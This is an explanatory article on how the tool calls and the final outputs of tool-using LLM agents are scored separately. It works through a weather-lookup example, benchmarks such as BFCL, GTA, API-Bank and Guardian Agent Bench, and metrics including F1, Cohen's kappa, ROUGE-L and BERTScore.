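# Scoring the outputs of tool-using LLM agents separately from their tool calls

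## What does a tool-using agent produce, and which parts can be scored?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to respond to a prompt with more text. On its own it cannot check today's weather or cancel an order, so developers connect it to outside programs called tools, such as search engines, databases and booking systems. An agent is an LLM that uses these tools in a loop. It requests a tool, reads the result, and then either requests another or answers. Companies use agents to handle refunds, query their records, write research reports and fix software.

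A tool-using agent can fail in more ways than a chatbot. It can call the wrong tool, or call the right one and misreport the result. Evaluators therefore distinguish invocation correctness (whether the agent called the right tools, with the right arguments, in an acceptable order) from output quality (how good the agent's final output is).

### One run, step by step

Suppose a user types, "What is the temperature in London? Answer in one sentence, in Celsius." The developer has supplied a tool named get_temperature, which takes a city as its only argument and returns the city's name and temperature. It returns 14 °C for London and 11 °C for Manchester.

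OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides such a run into five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name (get_temperature) and arguments (city: London). The application, not the model, then runs the tool. It sends the result, 14 °C, back to the model as the observation. Finally, the model either writes its answer, "It is 14 °C in London", or requests another call.

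When a tool returns a temperature, the model receives it as text, alongside the user's question and everything else in the prompt. Nothing forces the model to repeat the number correctly in its final response, so even a perfect tool call doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Longer tasks repeat the middle of this sequence, the calls and their results. In Anthropic's agent software, the cycle continues until the model produces a response with no tool calls. This may take one or two turns for a simple question about files and dozens of calls for a rewrite of a program. The trajectory is the full record of reasoning, calls, observations and final answer. The output is only the end result, which can be a sentence, a report, a file or a changed database record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking, where the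 check is whether a reservation exists in the database. The announcement and the reservation are both outputs, and they may not match.

### How evaluators score the call

The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) breaks the scoring of a single tool call into several checks. The first is whether the request needed a tool. If it did, the next checks are whether the agent picked the right tool, identified the parameters it requires, and gave them the right values. For tasks with several calls, the order of the calls matters too.

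The usual way to score a tool call is to compare it with a stored correct call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known benchmark of this kind. It parses the agent's call into an abstract syntax tree, which breaks a line of code into its function name and arguments so that a program can compare the parts. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a simplified version of the benchmark, shows one item in full. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the odds of exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The stored correct call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The item does not cover what the agent then tells the user about those odds.

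*Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses, because a program does the matching. A language model can also apply the rules. *UniACE* (2026) writes them into a prompt, including the requirement that the function name match exactly, including capitalization. With either method, comparing syntax can miss a wrong or invented argument value in a well-formed call, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out. They note that some benchmarks run the call and inspect the result for this reason.

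*AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the simplest formulas. Tool selection accuracy is the number of steps with the right tool divided by all steps. Argument accuracy is the number of calls with correct arguments divided by all calls, and execution success is the share of calls that ran without failing. If the agent in the example asks get_temperature for Manchester, it scores 1 for selection, 0 for arguments and 1 for execution. A single "tool score" can hide that pattern or expose it, depending on who designed it:

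- *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) computes a tool-selection score that ignores arguments, so a call for Manchester would earn full marks.
- *Agent Seer* (2026) scores need, selection, order and arguments separately, and lets one error spread: a wrong parameter name also zeroes the marks for value, type and format.
- *UniToolCall* (2026) reports a strict score, in which one flawed call reduces the whole instance to 0, beside a flexible one that gives credit for the share of correct calls.

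*Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, offers three ways to match an agent's sequence of tool calls against a reference sequence. An exact match allows no missing, extra or reordered calls. An in-order match requires every reference call in the same order but allows other calls in between. An any-order match also requires every reference call and allows extra ones, but accepts them in any order. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* adds two graded measures: precision, the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made.

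Say the agent asks for London's temperature and then, needlessly, for Manchester's, while the reference contains only the London call. One of its two calls was right, so precision is 1/2 = 0.5. It made the one call it had to make, so recall is 1/1 = 1. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The same run therefore scores 0 on exact match, 0.67 on F1 and 1 on any-order match. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. When precision and recall are close, F1 barely differs from the average. For example, Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* shows a sample result with precision 0.85 and recall 1.0, for an F1 of 0.92.

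Sources disagree about how much tool calls should count. Anthropic's engineers found that checking for a fixed sequence of calls made tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes the test designer didn't foresee, so they generally prefer to grade what the agent produced. ADK recommends exact matching for workflows in which a small deviation changes the result. The two positions overlap, since Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent requires an identity check among the calls. Refunding the right amount is not a success if the agent hasn't verified the recipient's identity.

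### Three questions about the output

When evaluators score an output separately from the tool call, they check whether the output agrees with a reference answer, whether the observations support it (faithfulness), and whether it follows the instructions (instruction adherence).

Commercial evaluation kits divide the work in roughly this way. AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*, a list of the scorers in Amazon's agent platform, has entries for correctness, faithfulness and instruction following, and separate ones for tool selection and tool parameters. ADK can compare a final response with a stored one, check its sentences against the tool results, or judge it against yes-or-no requirements that the developer has written. The labels do not match exactly. AWS defines correctness as factual accuracy, whereas a reference answer is only someone's record of the facts, and a recorded temperature can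 be out of date within the hour.

The London example shows how the three questions differ. The reference answer is 14 °C in London, and the instructions are to answer in one sentence, using Celsius.

| City in the call | Output | Agrees with the reference? | Observation supports it? | Follows the instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | "It is 14 °C in London." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| London | "It is 57.2 °F in London." | Yes | Yes | No |
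| London | "It is 11 °C in London." | No | No | Yes |
| Manchester | "It is 14 °C in London." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manchester | "It is 11 °C in Manchester." | No | Yes | Yes |

The Fahrenheit answer gives the same temperature in the wrong unit. A scorer that converts units will match it to the reference, but a plain string comparison will not. The answer "14 °C in London" after a call for Manchester is a lucky guess, because the agent saw only Manchester's reading. It matches the reference, so the error can be detected only by checking the answer against the observation. "It is 11 °C in Manchester" is the reverse case, an accurate report of a lookup for the wrong city, though the user can at least see from the sentence that something went wrong.

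That last answer passes on instructions only because the table lists just the unit and the length as instructions. A scorer that also counted "in London" as an instruction would fail it. Evaluators have to decide in advance which parts of a request are instructions and which are part of the question, or they will penalize the same mistake under two criteria.

The misreport "11 °C in London" is the most important case for scoring calls and outputs separately. The agent chose the right tool and argument, so it gets full marks on every call metric described above, but the user still receives a false temperature. In the lucky guess, the call is faulty but the answer matches the reference. An evaluator who used only one of the two scores would pass one of these runs, though keeping the scores from affecting each other takes some design.

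### When the output is another agent's input

An agent's output sometimes goes to another system instead of a person. A specialised agent does one job, such as querying a database or searching the web, and a larger system calls it as if it were a tool. In the simplest pattern documented by AI SDK, a programming library, the main agent has a tool whose code runs a second agent. Anthropic says that in its own version, the second agent's intermediate calls and results stay inside it, and only its final message returns to the main agent.

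So the specialised agent's output is the parent's observation. For example, a travel planner asks a weather agent about London. The weather agent receives 14 °C from its tool but reports 11 °C. The planner receives only this report and tells the user to pack for 11 °C. A faithfulness check on the planner will pass this advice because it matches everything the planner received. The error shows up only when the weather agent's report is compared with its tool's reading.

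### Scorers, and how to score them

A scorer is anything that assigns a score, such as a string comparison, a program that inspects a database, a person, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score another model's output. LLM judges are popular because they can recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing, such as "fourteen degrees" and "14 °C", which a string comparison treats as different. ADK's judge compares the agent's response with a reference and labels it valid or invalid. ADK runs the judge several times (five in the sample configuration) and takes the majority verdict. Other designs ask the judge for a score on a scale, such as 0 to 10 in *Agent Seer*.

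Judges also make mistakes, and their verdicts can change from one run to the next, so Anthropic advises developers to calibrate them closely against human experts. In practice that means giving the same outputs to both and counting. Take 100 invented outputs:

| | Person: wrong | Person: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Judge: acceptable | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

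Precision and recall apply here as they did to tool calls, with the person's labels as the reference. The judge flagged 25 outputs, and 15 of them were wrong, so its precision is 15/25 = 0.6. There were 20 wrong outputs in total, so its recall is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is again about 0.67.

Judge and person agree on 85 of the 100 outputs, which sounds better than it is. Most of the outputs were acceptable, so a judge that approved everything without reading it would agree with the person 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

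kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from the totals. The judge marks 25% of cases "wrong" and the person 20%, so if their verdicts were independent, both would choose "wrong" in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of cases and "acceptable" in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, which is what the judge that approves everything gets.

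Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong outputs as well as on the judge. If the judge and the person each marked half of the outputs as wrong and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would drop to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.7. So kappas from datasets with very different error rates are not directly comparable, even when raw agreement is identical.

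## How can an output be scored apart from the tool call behind it?

An agent builds its answer from what its tools return, so a mistake in a call usually carries over into the output. To score the output separately, evaluators have to decide what to compare it with and whether the agent should answer from its own calls or from correct ones they supply.

### Four combinations of call and output

Crossing a right or wrong call with a good or bad output gives four cases. In the London example, where get_temperature returns 14 °C for London and 11 °C for Manchester, they look like this:

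| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Right call (London) | "It is 14 °C in London." | "It is 11 °C in London." |
| Wrong call (Manchester) | "It is 14 °C in London." | "It is 11 °C in London." |

The sentences in the two rows are identical, so nobody can tell from the answer alone which call the agent made. The fix depends on the call, though. The developer needs to improve how the agent reads results if it called for London and reported 11 °C, or how it fills in arguments if it called for Manchester.

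A model can produce a good output after a wrong tool call because it may not need the tool. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compares multimodal agents, which work with images as well as text, with versions that had no access to tools. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved in at least one tool-free setting. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Any single tool-free setting could have a lower figure, since success in any of several settings counts. The benchmarks also test perception and reasoning, so the results may not apply to tasks where the model needs a tool to look up information, such as a customer's order number.

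Some scoring rules pass a run even when the tool call was wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) discusses a customer-service benchmark in which some tasks require the agent only to read the database. The benchmark passes any run on those tasks that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that looked up the wrong record, or nothing at all, would also pass.

### Which observation should the output match?

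The gold observation is what the tool returns when the agent calls it correctly for the request, which here is 14 °C for London. The agent receives this observation if its call is right and the tool's data haven't changed. A wrong call returns a different observation, so the agent's answer can match what it received but contradict the gold observation, or the reverse.

Suppose the agent calls get_temperature for Manchester, gets 11 °C, and answers, "It is 11 °C in London." A scorer that only searches the observation for the number 11 will pass this false answer. A scorer that checks the whole claim can catch the error, because get_temperature returns the city's name along with the temperature. If the tool returned only the number, the scorer would also need the call's argument to catch the error.

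| City in the call | Output | Number in the received observation? | Whole claim supported by it? | Matches the gold observation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | "It is 14 °C in London." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manchester | "It is 11 °C in London." | Yes | No | No |
| Manchester | "It is 11 °C in Manchester." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manchester | "It is 14 °C in London." | No | No | Yes |

Comparing the output with the received observation tests how well the agent reports what the tool returned, while comparing it with the gold observation tests whether the user got what they asked for. An evaluator who uses only the gold observation will penalize "It is 11 °C in Manchester" for a mistake already counted in the call score. One who uses only the received observation will pass that sentence, although it doesn't answer the question.

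Existing evaluations differ on whether the standard is what the agent received or the gold observation. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) presents TRACE, a scoring method that needs no reference. It collects what the agent has learned at each step in an "evidence bank" and judges later steps against that. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses the gold observation. Its scoring program runs every reference call and checks whether an identical result appeared anywhere in the agent's conversation. To pass, the agent must also have made all the reference calls with all the reference parameters. Neither condition covers what the agent told the user, so an agent could meet both, misreport a gold observation and still pass.

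Gold observations can also go out of date, especially when they come from search engines. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early tool-use benchmark, builds search results recorded at one point in time into its tools. *GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with working tools, uses questions whose answers stay fixed, such as a university's position in the 2024 rankings rather than its current position.

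### Scoring the call and the output of the same run

The most direct design lets the agent work on its own and then scores its calls and its answer separately. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 580 scenarios from six areas, including customer service, email and calendars. In one scenario, a customer asks to see all orders from the past 30 days, with each one's status, tracking number and delivery date. The agent should look up the customer and today's date, then request the orders for the right dates. The simulated tools return five orders, and the answer should list all five and point out the three that haven't arrived.

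Naik and colleagues use an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give each run two pass-or-fail verdicts. For the action verdict, the judge compares the agent's calls with a reference sequence, checking tools, arguments and order. They dropped scenarios with several equally valid sequences because those made the verdicts inconsistent. For the response verdict, the judge sees the request, the calls, the tool results, the agent's answer and a list of criteria for that scenario. It is told to check that the agent reported the tool results accurately, even if the data seem unusual.

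This response score mixes the two comparisons described above. The judge checks the answer against what the agent received, but the scenario's criteria can also list expected values, which come from the correct calls. After a wrong call, the expected values may conflict with what the agent received, and the judge's prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

The best result came from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, running on the agent platform of Vectara, the company behind the benchmark. It got the response right in 82.6% of cases, the action right in 82.8%, and both right in 74.8%. (These are averages over the six areas, with equal weight for each.) Subtraction gives the other cases:

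- response right, action wrong: 82.6 − 74.8 = 7.8%
- action right, response wrong: 82.8 − 74.8 = 8.0%
- both wrong: 100 − 74.8 − 7.8 − 8.0 = 9.4%

| | Response right | Response wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action right | 74.8 | 8.0 | 82.8 |
| Action wrong | 7.8 | 9.4 | 17.2 |
| Total | 82.6 | 17.4 | 100 |

The response was right in 74.8/82.8 = 90.3% of cases where the action was right, and in 7.8/17.2 = 45.3% of cases where the action was wrong. If the two were independent, both would be right in 0.826 × 0.828 = 68.4% of cases, not the observed 74.8%. Cohen's kappa, treating the two verdicts as if they came from two raters, is about 0.45, so the scores are related, but neither can replace the other.

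*Agent Seer* reports a weaker link, a correlation of 0.23 between tool-calling scores and conversational coherence (1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none). But it scored test scenarios written automatically instead of agent runs, and coherence reflects flow and completeness more than truth.

The 45.3% is less surprising given what counts as a wrong action. Of this agent's action failures, 22.4% were repeated calls, and an agent that repeats a call can still have all the information it needs. Another 46.7% were missing calls. One example from the benchmark is an agent that creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. That agent can still truthfully report that it created the event.

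Judge errors are a more serious problem for these numbers. In Naik and colleagues' check, the judge agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 cases (93.3%), so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 84% to 97%. If an agent's calls and responses were always both right or both wrong, and the judge got each verdict wrong 6.7% of the time, independently, about 0.067 × 0.933 = 6.2% of runs would appear as "response right, action wrong" and another 6.2% as "action right, response wrong", although no such runs exist. The measured 7.8% and 8.0% aren't far above that. The judge may well tend to get both verdicts wrong on the same run, which would make the false counts smaller, but the split is still much less certain than the reported precision implies.

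Larger differences are easier to trust. On the benchmark's business-intelligence scenarios, with both models running in the LlamaIndex framework, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro got both parts right in 67.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 72.5%. There are only 77 of these scenarios, so the gap is about four of them. The two models failed in different ways, though:

| | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
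| Both right | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| Response right, action wrong | 23.0 | 6.0 |
| Action right, response wrong | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Both wrong | 3.0 | 9.0 |

GPT-5.2 Pro's main weakness here was its tool calls, whereas Claude more often made the right calls and then gave a bad answer. One way to combine the two scores is to require both the calls and the answer to be right, but that would hide this difference.

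Scoring both the tool call and the output doesn't show what the output would have been after a better call. When both are wrong, the agent may have had nothing useful to report, or it might have misreported whatever it received. The evaluator has to intervene in the run to find out which explanation is right.

### Supplying the correct call

An evaluator can write the correct call and its result into the transcript and ask the model only for what comes next. Every model then works from the same result, so differences in the output can't come from differences in the calls. During a live run, the application can instead execute the correct call whatever the model requested, but the model then receives a result that doesn't match its request, which may confuse it.

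API-Bank is an early example of scoring tool calls and responses separately. It has 73 tools and 314 dialogues containing 753 calls. A call counts as correct if it performs the same database query or change as the annotated call and returns the same result. Li and colleagues scored responses with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording reappears in the same order. They included an already written call in the prompt for the response test, so the model didn't have to produce one.

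The two scores ranked OpenAI's models differently. GPT-4 made 60.24% of its calls correctly and GPT-3.5 made 47.16%, but GPT-3.5 had the higher ROUGE-L, 0.427 against 0.391. GPT-3.5's ROUGE-L lead came from the easier dialogues. In the hardest group, which required planning several calls and searching for the right tools, GPT-4 was ahead on both measures. ROUGE-L rewards phrasing similar to the reference response, so GPT-3.5 may simply have written more like the annotators. The benchmark is still in use, but not always for both scores. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) uses it to test the choice of tool and arguments, although each item also includes a final response.

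GTA has 14 working tools and 229 human-written tasks, each with one or two images. Annotators ran the tools themselves and recorded every step as a reference solution. Wang and colleagues then tested models in two modes. In step-by-step mode, the model receives the first *n* steps of the reference solution and has to predict step *n* + 1. No tools run, and an error at one step can't affect the next. Separate scores cover tool choice, arguments and the final summary, which the model writes after seeing all the correct steps. In end-to-end mode, the model calls the tools itself and has to reach the final answer without the reference steps.

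OpenCompass' *GTA* (2024), the benchmark's code repository, adds results for models up to March 2025. They are old by now, but they show how far the scores can come apart:

| Model | Arguments (step-by-step) | Final summary (step-by-step) | Final answer (end-to-end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.88 | 75.00 | 46.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.49 | 66.05 | 44.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.57 | 65.75 | 9.06 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.31 | 69.06 | 8.32 |
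| QwQ-32B | 0.00 | 47.50 | 27.31 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B were almost equal at summarizing a correct set of steps, but working alone, DeepSeek-V3 scored 44.78 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.06. Llama-3-70B summarized better than either and still did worst on final answers. These weaker models probably lost most of their points before they had anything to summarize. That fits Wang and colleagues' finding that, among the 16 models they tested, argument accuracy correlated most strongly with final-answer accuracy.

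QwQ-32B is the exception, scoring zero on arguments in step-by-step mode but 27.31 on final answers. It may have taken routes that differed from the reference, or it may have handled the format of the supplied steps poorly. Either way, a model's score on a single step, with other steps supplied, doesn't always predict what it does on its own. The two modes are also separate runs, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure errors caused by bad calls.

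Supplied steps also leave out much of what can go wrong in practice. Wang and colleagues discarded tasks on which a tool gave an inaccurate result, for example when text recognition misread a diagram, so the summary score applies only to correct observations. Evaluators can test how a model handles its own mistakes or a failed tool by supplying a corrupted call or result.

GTA doesn't score the output for 57 of its 229 tasks. These tasks ask for an image, and the benchmark instead checks the parameters the model sent to the image tool, on the reasoning that they determine the image. This is practical, but it makes the output score the same as the call score. One of GTA's two overall answer scores includes these tasks, and the figures in the table exclude them.

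Later papers that use GTA separate outputs from tool calls less fully. *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026) reports three scores: answer accuracy, the share of code that runs without errors, and a tool accuracy that covers both tool selection and summarization. A model that picks tools well but summarizes badly could get the same tool accuracy as one with the opposite problem. *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (2025) reports the same three scores, and its tuned version of a 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.26 on answers and 72.41 on tools. The answer score is well above GPT-4's in the original test, but it is impossible to tell from these numbers how much of the gain came from better reporting.

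*GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's successor, keeps the old tasks under the name GTA-Atomic and adds GTA-Workflow, a set of long, open-ended jobs such as data analysis and marketing plans. According to OpenCompass' *GTA* (2026), the workflow part scores what the agent delivers and can grade commercial agents from their final results alone. It can therefore test products whose internal calls are hidden, but it then gives no separate score for those calls. Wang and colleagues report scores below 50% on the atomic tasks and 14.39% on the workflows. A low workflow score could come from poor calls, poor reporting or both.

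### Scoring only the runs whose calls were correct

A simpler way to isolate reporting is to let agents run freely, discard every run with a wrong call, and score the outputs of the rest. This needs no special prompts, and the agent reports on results it obtained itself. However, each agent is then scored only on tasks where it made the right calls, so agents may be compared on different sets of tasks.

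In a made-up example, two agents attempt 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. They are equally good at reporting. After a correct call, each gives a good output on 95% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones. Both make the right calls on all the easy tasks, but Agent A makes them on 30 of the hard tasks and Agent B on only 10.

| | Correct calls, easy | Correct calls, hard | Good outputs after a correct call | Share |
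|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 30 | 57 + 21 = 78 | 78/90 = 86.7% |
| Agent B | 60 | 10 | 57 + 7 = 64 | 64/70 = 91.4% |

Agent B appears to be the better reporter because it failed early on the hard tasks and so never had to report on them.

Something like this may explain one result in Guardian Agent Bench. In LangChain, another agent framework, Naik and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 got both parts right in 74.0% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 66.7%. Dividing these figures by those for the action alone puts DeepSeek slightly ahead, with 66.7/73.2 = 91.1% against 74.0/82.0 = 90.2%. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek reports better, because the difference is under one point and Claude leads by between two and three points on the other two frameworks. But the gap between the models is small once runs with wrong calls are excluded.

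The benchmark's results also suggest that the runs left after filtering for correct calls may be easier. Claude's overall score fell from 82.3 on scenarios that needed one round of calls to 51.2 on those that needed seven. If errors in the calls account for part of that drop, the filter removes more of the long scenarios than the short ones, and the long ones also give the agent more results to report.

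Evaluators can unintentionally score only a selection of runs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* examines HAL, a public leaderboard that ran the same models in two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). On the customer-service benchmark, the grading program ran after some endings, such as a transfer to a human agent, but not after others. It graded 98% of the runs in the Tool-Calling scaffold and 51% of those in the Generalist scaffold. The published results put Tool-Calling 13 points ahead across nine models. Replaying the agents' actions and grading every run reduced that lead to a tie.

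The tie needs careful interpretation because most of the Generalist's gain came from the read-only tasks that pass whenever the database stays unchanged, and it still trailed for seven of the nine models. Even so, a 13-point gap had depended largely on which runs were graded.

Evaluators who filter by correct calls can make their comparisons less misleading by publishing how many runs passed the filter and by comparing agents only on tasks where all of them called correctly. In the example above, if Agent B's 10 hard tasks are among Agent A's 30, both agents would be expected to score 64/70 on the shared set, which removes the false advantage. But only 10 of those 70 tasks are hard, so the shared set provides little evidence about how well the agents report on hard tasks. To measure that, the evaluator would have to supply the correct calls.

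## How is an output compared with a reference answer?

A reference answer is only useful with a rule for deciding whether an output agrees with it. The strictest rules compare the two character by character, and the most permissive use a language model to judge whether they mean the same thing.

Suppose the reference answer to the London request is "It is 14 °C in London." One agent answers, "London is at 14 degrees Celsius", which is correct but worded differently. Another answers, "It is 11 °C in London", which repeats the reference almost word for word but gets the temperature wrong. A scorer should accept the first answer and reject the second.

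### Comparing strings and numbers

Exact match gives 1 if the two strings are identical after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Normalisation usually converts text to lower case and removes punctuation and extra spaces, so "it is 14 °c in london" would score 1. Both test answers score 0. Exact match typically errs by rejecting a correct answer for its wording, so it works best when the answer is a name or a single number. Normalisation can also make a wrong answer match, for example when a program strips all punctuation and turns −14 into 14.

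A required-substring check scores an output 1 if it contains a stored string, here "14". It accepts the paraphrase and rejects the wrong answer. It typically errs by accepting an output that contains the string for some other reason, such as "It is 11 °C in London, down from 14 °C yesterday." The choice of string also matters, since requiring "14 °C" would reject the paraphrase.

Numeric match extracts the numbers from both texts and accepts a value x for a reference value r if they are close enough:

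absolute tolerance: |x − r| ≤ t
relative tolerance: |x − r| ≤ p × |r|

With an absolute tolerance of t = 0.01, the paraphrase passes and 11 fails. With a relative tolerance of p = 0.05, anything from 13.3 to 14.7 passes for a reference of 14. Numeric match ignores units and what the number describes, so "14 °C in Manchester" passes and the equivalent 57.2 °F fails. The tolerance also has to suit the size of the numbers. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 accepts 0.004 for a reference of 0.012, which is three times as large, but rejects 1,235 for a reference of 1,234.56, even though it is correctly rounded.

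### Word overlap and embeddings

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, and F1 combines them as it does for tool calls. The reference, the paraphrase and the wrong answer each have six words, counting "°C" as one. The paraphrase shares "London", "is" and "14" with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 3/6 = 0.5. The wrong answer shares every word except the number and scores 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

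ROUGE-L, which API-Bank used to score responses, also considers word order. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of each text to get precision and recall. For the paraphrase, that sequence is "is 14", so the score is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. The wrong answer has five words in the same order as the reference and again scores 0.83. ROUGE-L has the same weakness as token F1, and it also penalizes a correct answer for putting "London" first.

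BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context, and words with related uses get similar lists. To compute precision, the scorer pairs each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities. To compute recall, it pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the output and averages again. It then combines precision and recall into F1.

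Suppose, using invented similarities, that the paraphrase's three shared words average 0.95 and its other three average 0.75, giving a score of 0.85. In the wrong answer, five words match perfectly, and 11 and 14 have a similarity of 0.9 because both are small numbers in the same position. That answer scores higher, at (5 + 0.9)/6 ≈ 0.98. Errors typically occur when related words are treated as interchangeable even though the difference between them determines whether the answer is correct.

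### Asking a language model whether two answers match

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference and the output, and checks whether the output agrees with the reference. It should accept the paraphrase and 57.2 °F, and reject 11 °C. It typically errs by accepting an answer that is vague or nearly right, such as "between 11 and 14 °C". How often this error occurs depends on the model and on how precisely the prompt defines a match.

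Taking a majority vote over several runs of the judge, as ADK does, reduces random errors. If each run were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 99% of the time. But when a judge misinterprets an answer, it will often make the same error in all five runs, and voting doesn't correct that.

| Scorer | "London is at 14 degrees Celsius." (correct) | "It is 11 °C in London." (wrong) |
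|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Required substring "14" | 1 | 0 |
| Numeric match, tolerance 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| BERTScore (invented similarities) | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| LLM judge, if it works as intended | 1 | 0 |

The three similarity measures score the wrong answer higher than the correct one, so no pass mark could accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one. Longer answers make this worse, because one wrong number in an otherwise identical 100-word answer lowers token F1 only to 0.99. Tool-using agents' answers often depend on a single value from an observation, so these scores are weak evidence of whether their answers are correct.

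### Short answers in GAIA and BrowseComp

GAIA tests general assistants on 466 questions that involve web browsing, files and other tools. The questions have short, fixed answers, which avoids much of the difficulty of comparing an output with a reference. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on GAIA describes the metric as exact-match accuracy against annotated answers, while Steel.dev, which tracks agent leaderboards, describes it as quasi-exact match with no partial credit. GAIA's scoring code compares numbers as numbers, splits lists into items, and ignores case and punctuation in text.

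GAIA's prompt instructs the agent to answer with a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. An agent that finds the right fact can still fail if it answers in a full sentence, so the score partly reflects how well the agent follows formatting instructions. Steel.dev lists answer formatting among the skills that GAIA rankings reward.

A June 2026 entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* scored 93.36% on the test set, with 97.85% on the easiest of the three levels and 87.76% on the hardest. The entry combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the score can't be credited to any one model.

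BrowseComp, from OpenAI, asks for facts that are hard to find but easy to check. An LLM judge compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer, so phrasing matters less than it does in GAIA. Steel.dev ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first at 92.2%, with Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. LLM Reference lists Sol at 90.4% as a single agent and reports a multi-agent score separately, which probably explains why the two sites' figures for Sol differ.

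The tools also affect these scores. OpenRouter runs the same models with different search providers and search budgets. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 turns, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 91.3%. If the other scores are about as uncertain, the 1.4-point gap between Sol and Opus 5 on Steel.dev's list is too small to show which is better. The best systems score above 90% on both benchmarks, so even a few wrong reference answers would account for a large share of the remaining failures.

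### Answer scores beside tool scores

Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) report overlap and numeric scores alongside a full set of tool metrics in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*. They trained small Qwen3.5 models on synthetic examples. To build each example, they ran a sequence of tool calls, kept it only if every call worked, and then had a language model write a user request and reference answer to fit the results. This order guarantees that the tools can produce the data behind each reference, although a model still wrote the reference itself.

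The models were tested on 200 held-out tasks with three answer metrics. Completion rate is the share of tasks on which the agent gave any final answer. Token F1 measures how much the tokens in that answer overlap with those in the reference. Numeric match is the share of the reference's numbers that the answer gets right, within 0.01.

The tool metrics cover failed calls, calls to tools that don't exist, syntax errors, and agreement with the reference sequence of calls. Part of the results look like this:

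| Model | Gave an answer (%) | Token F1 | Numeric match (%) | Failed calls (%) | F1 on the set of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, before training | 53.5 | 0.09 | 5.85 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 9B, trained on calls and answers | 86.0 | 0.14 | 8.25 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 9B, trained on reasoning as well | 17.5 | 0.05 | 6.35 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 4B, trained on calls and answers | 59.5 | 0.15 | 9.83 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

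(9B and 4B are the models' sizes, in billions of parameters. The untrained model had its reasoning mode switched on.)

Almost every call ran successfully in all four cases, yet the share of tasks with an answer ranged from 17.5% to 86%. The model with the fewest failed calls was the least likely to answer. It made 6.68 calls per task in runs limited to eight turns, so it may often have kept calling tools until it ran out of turns.

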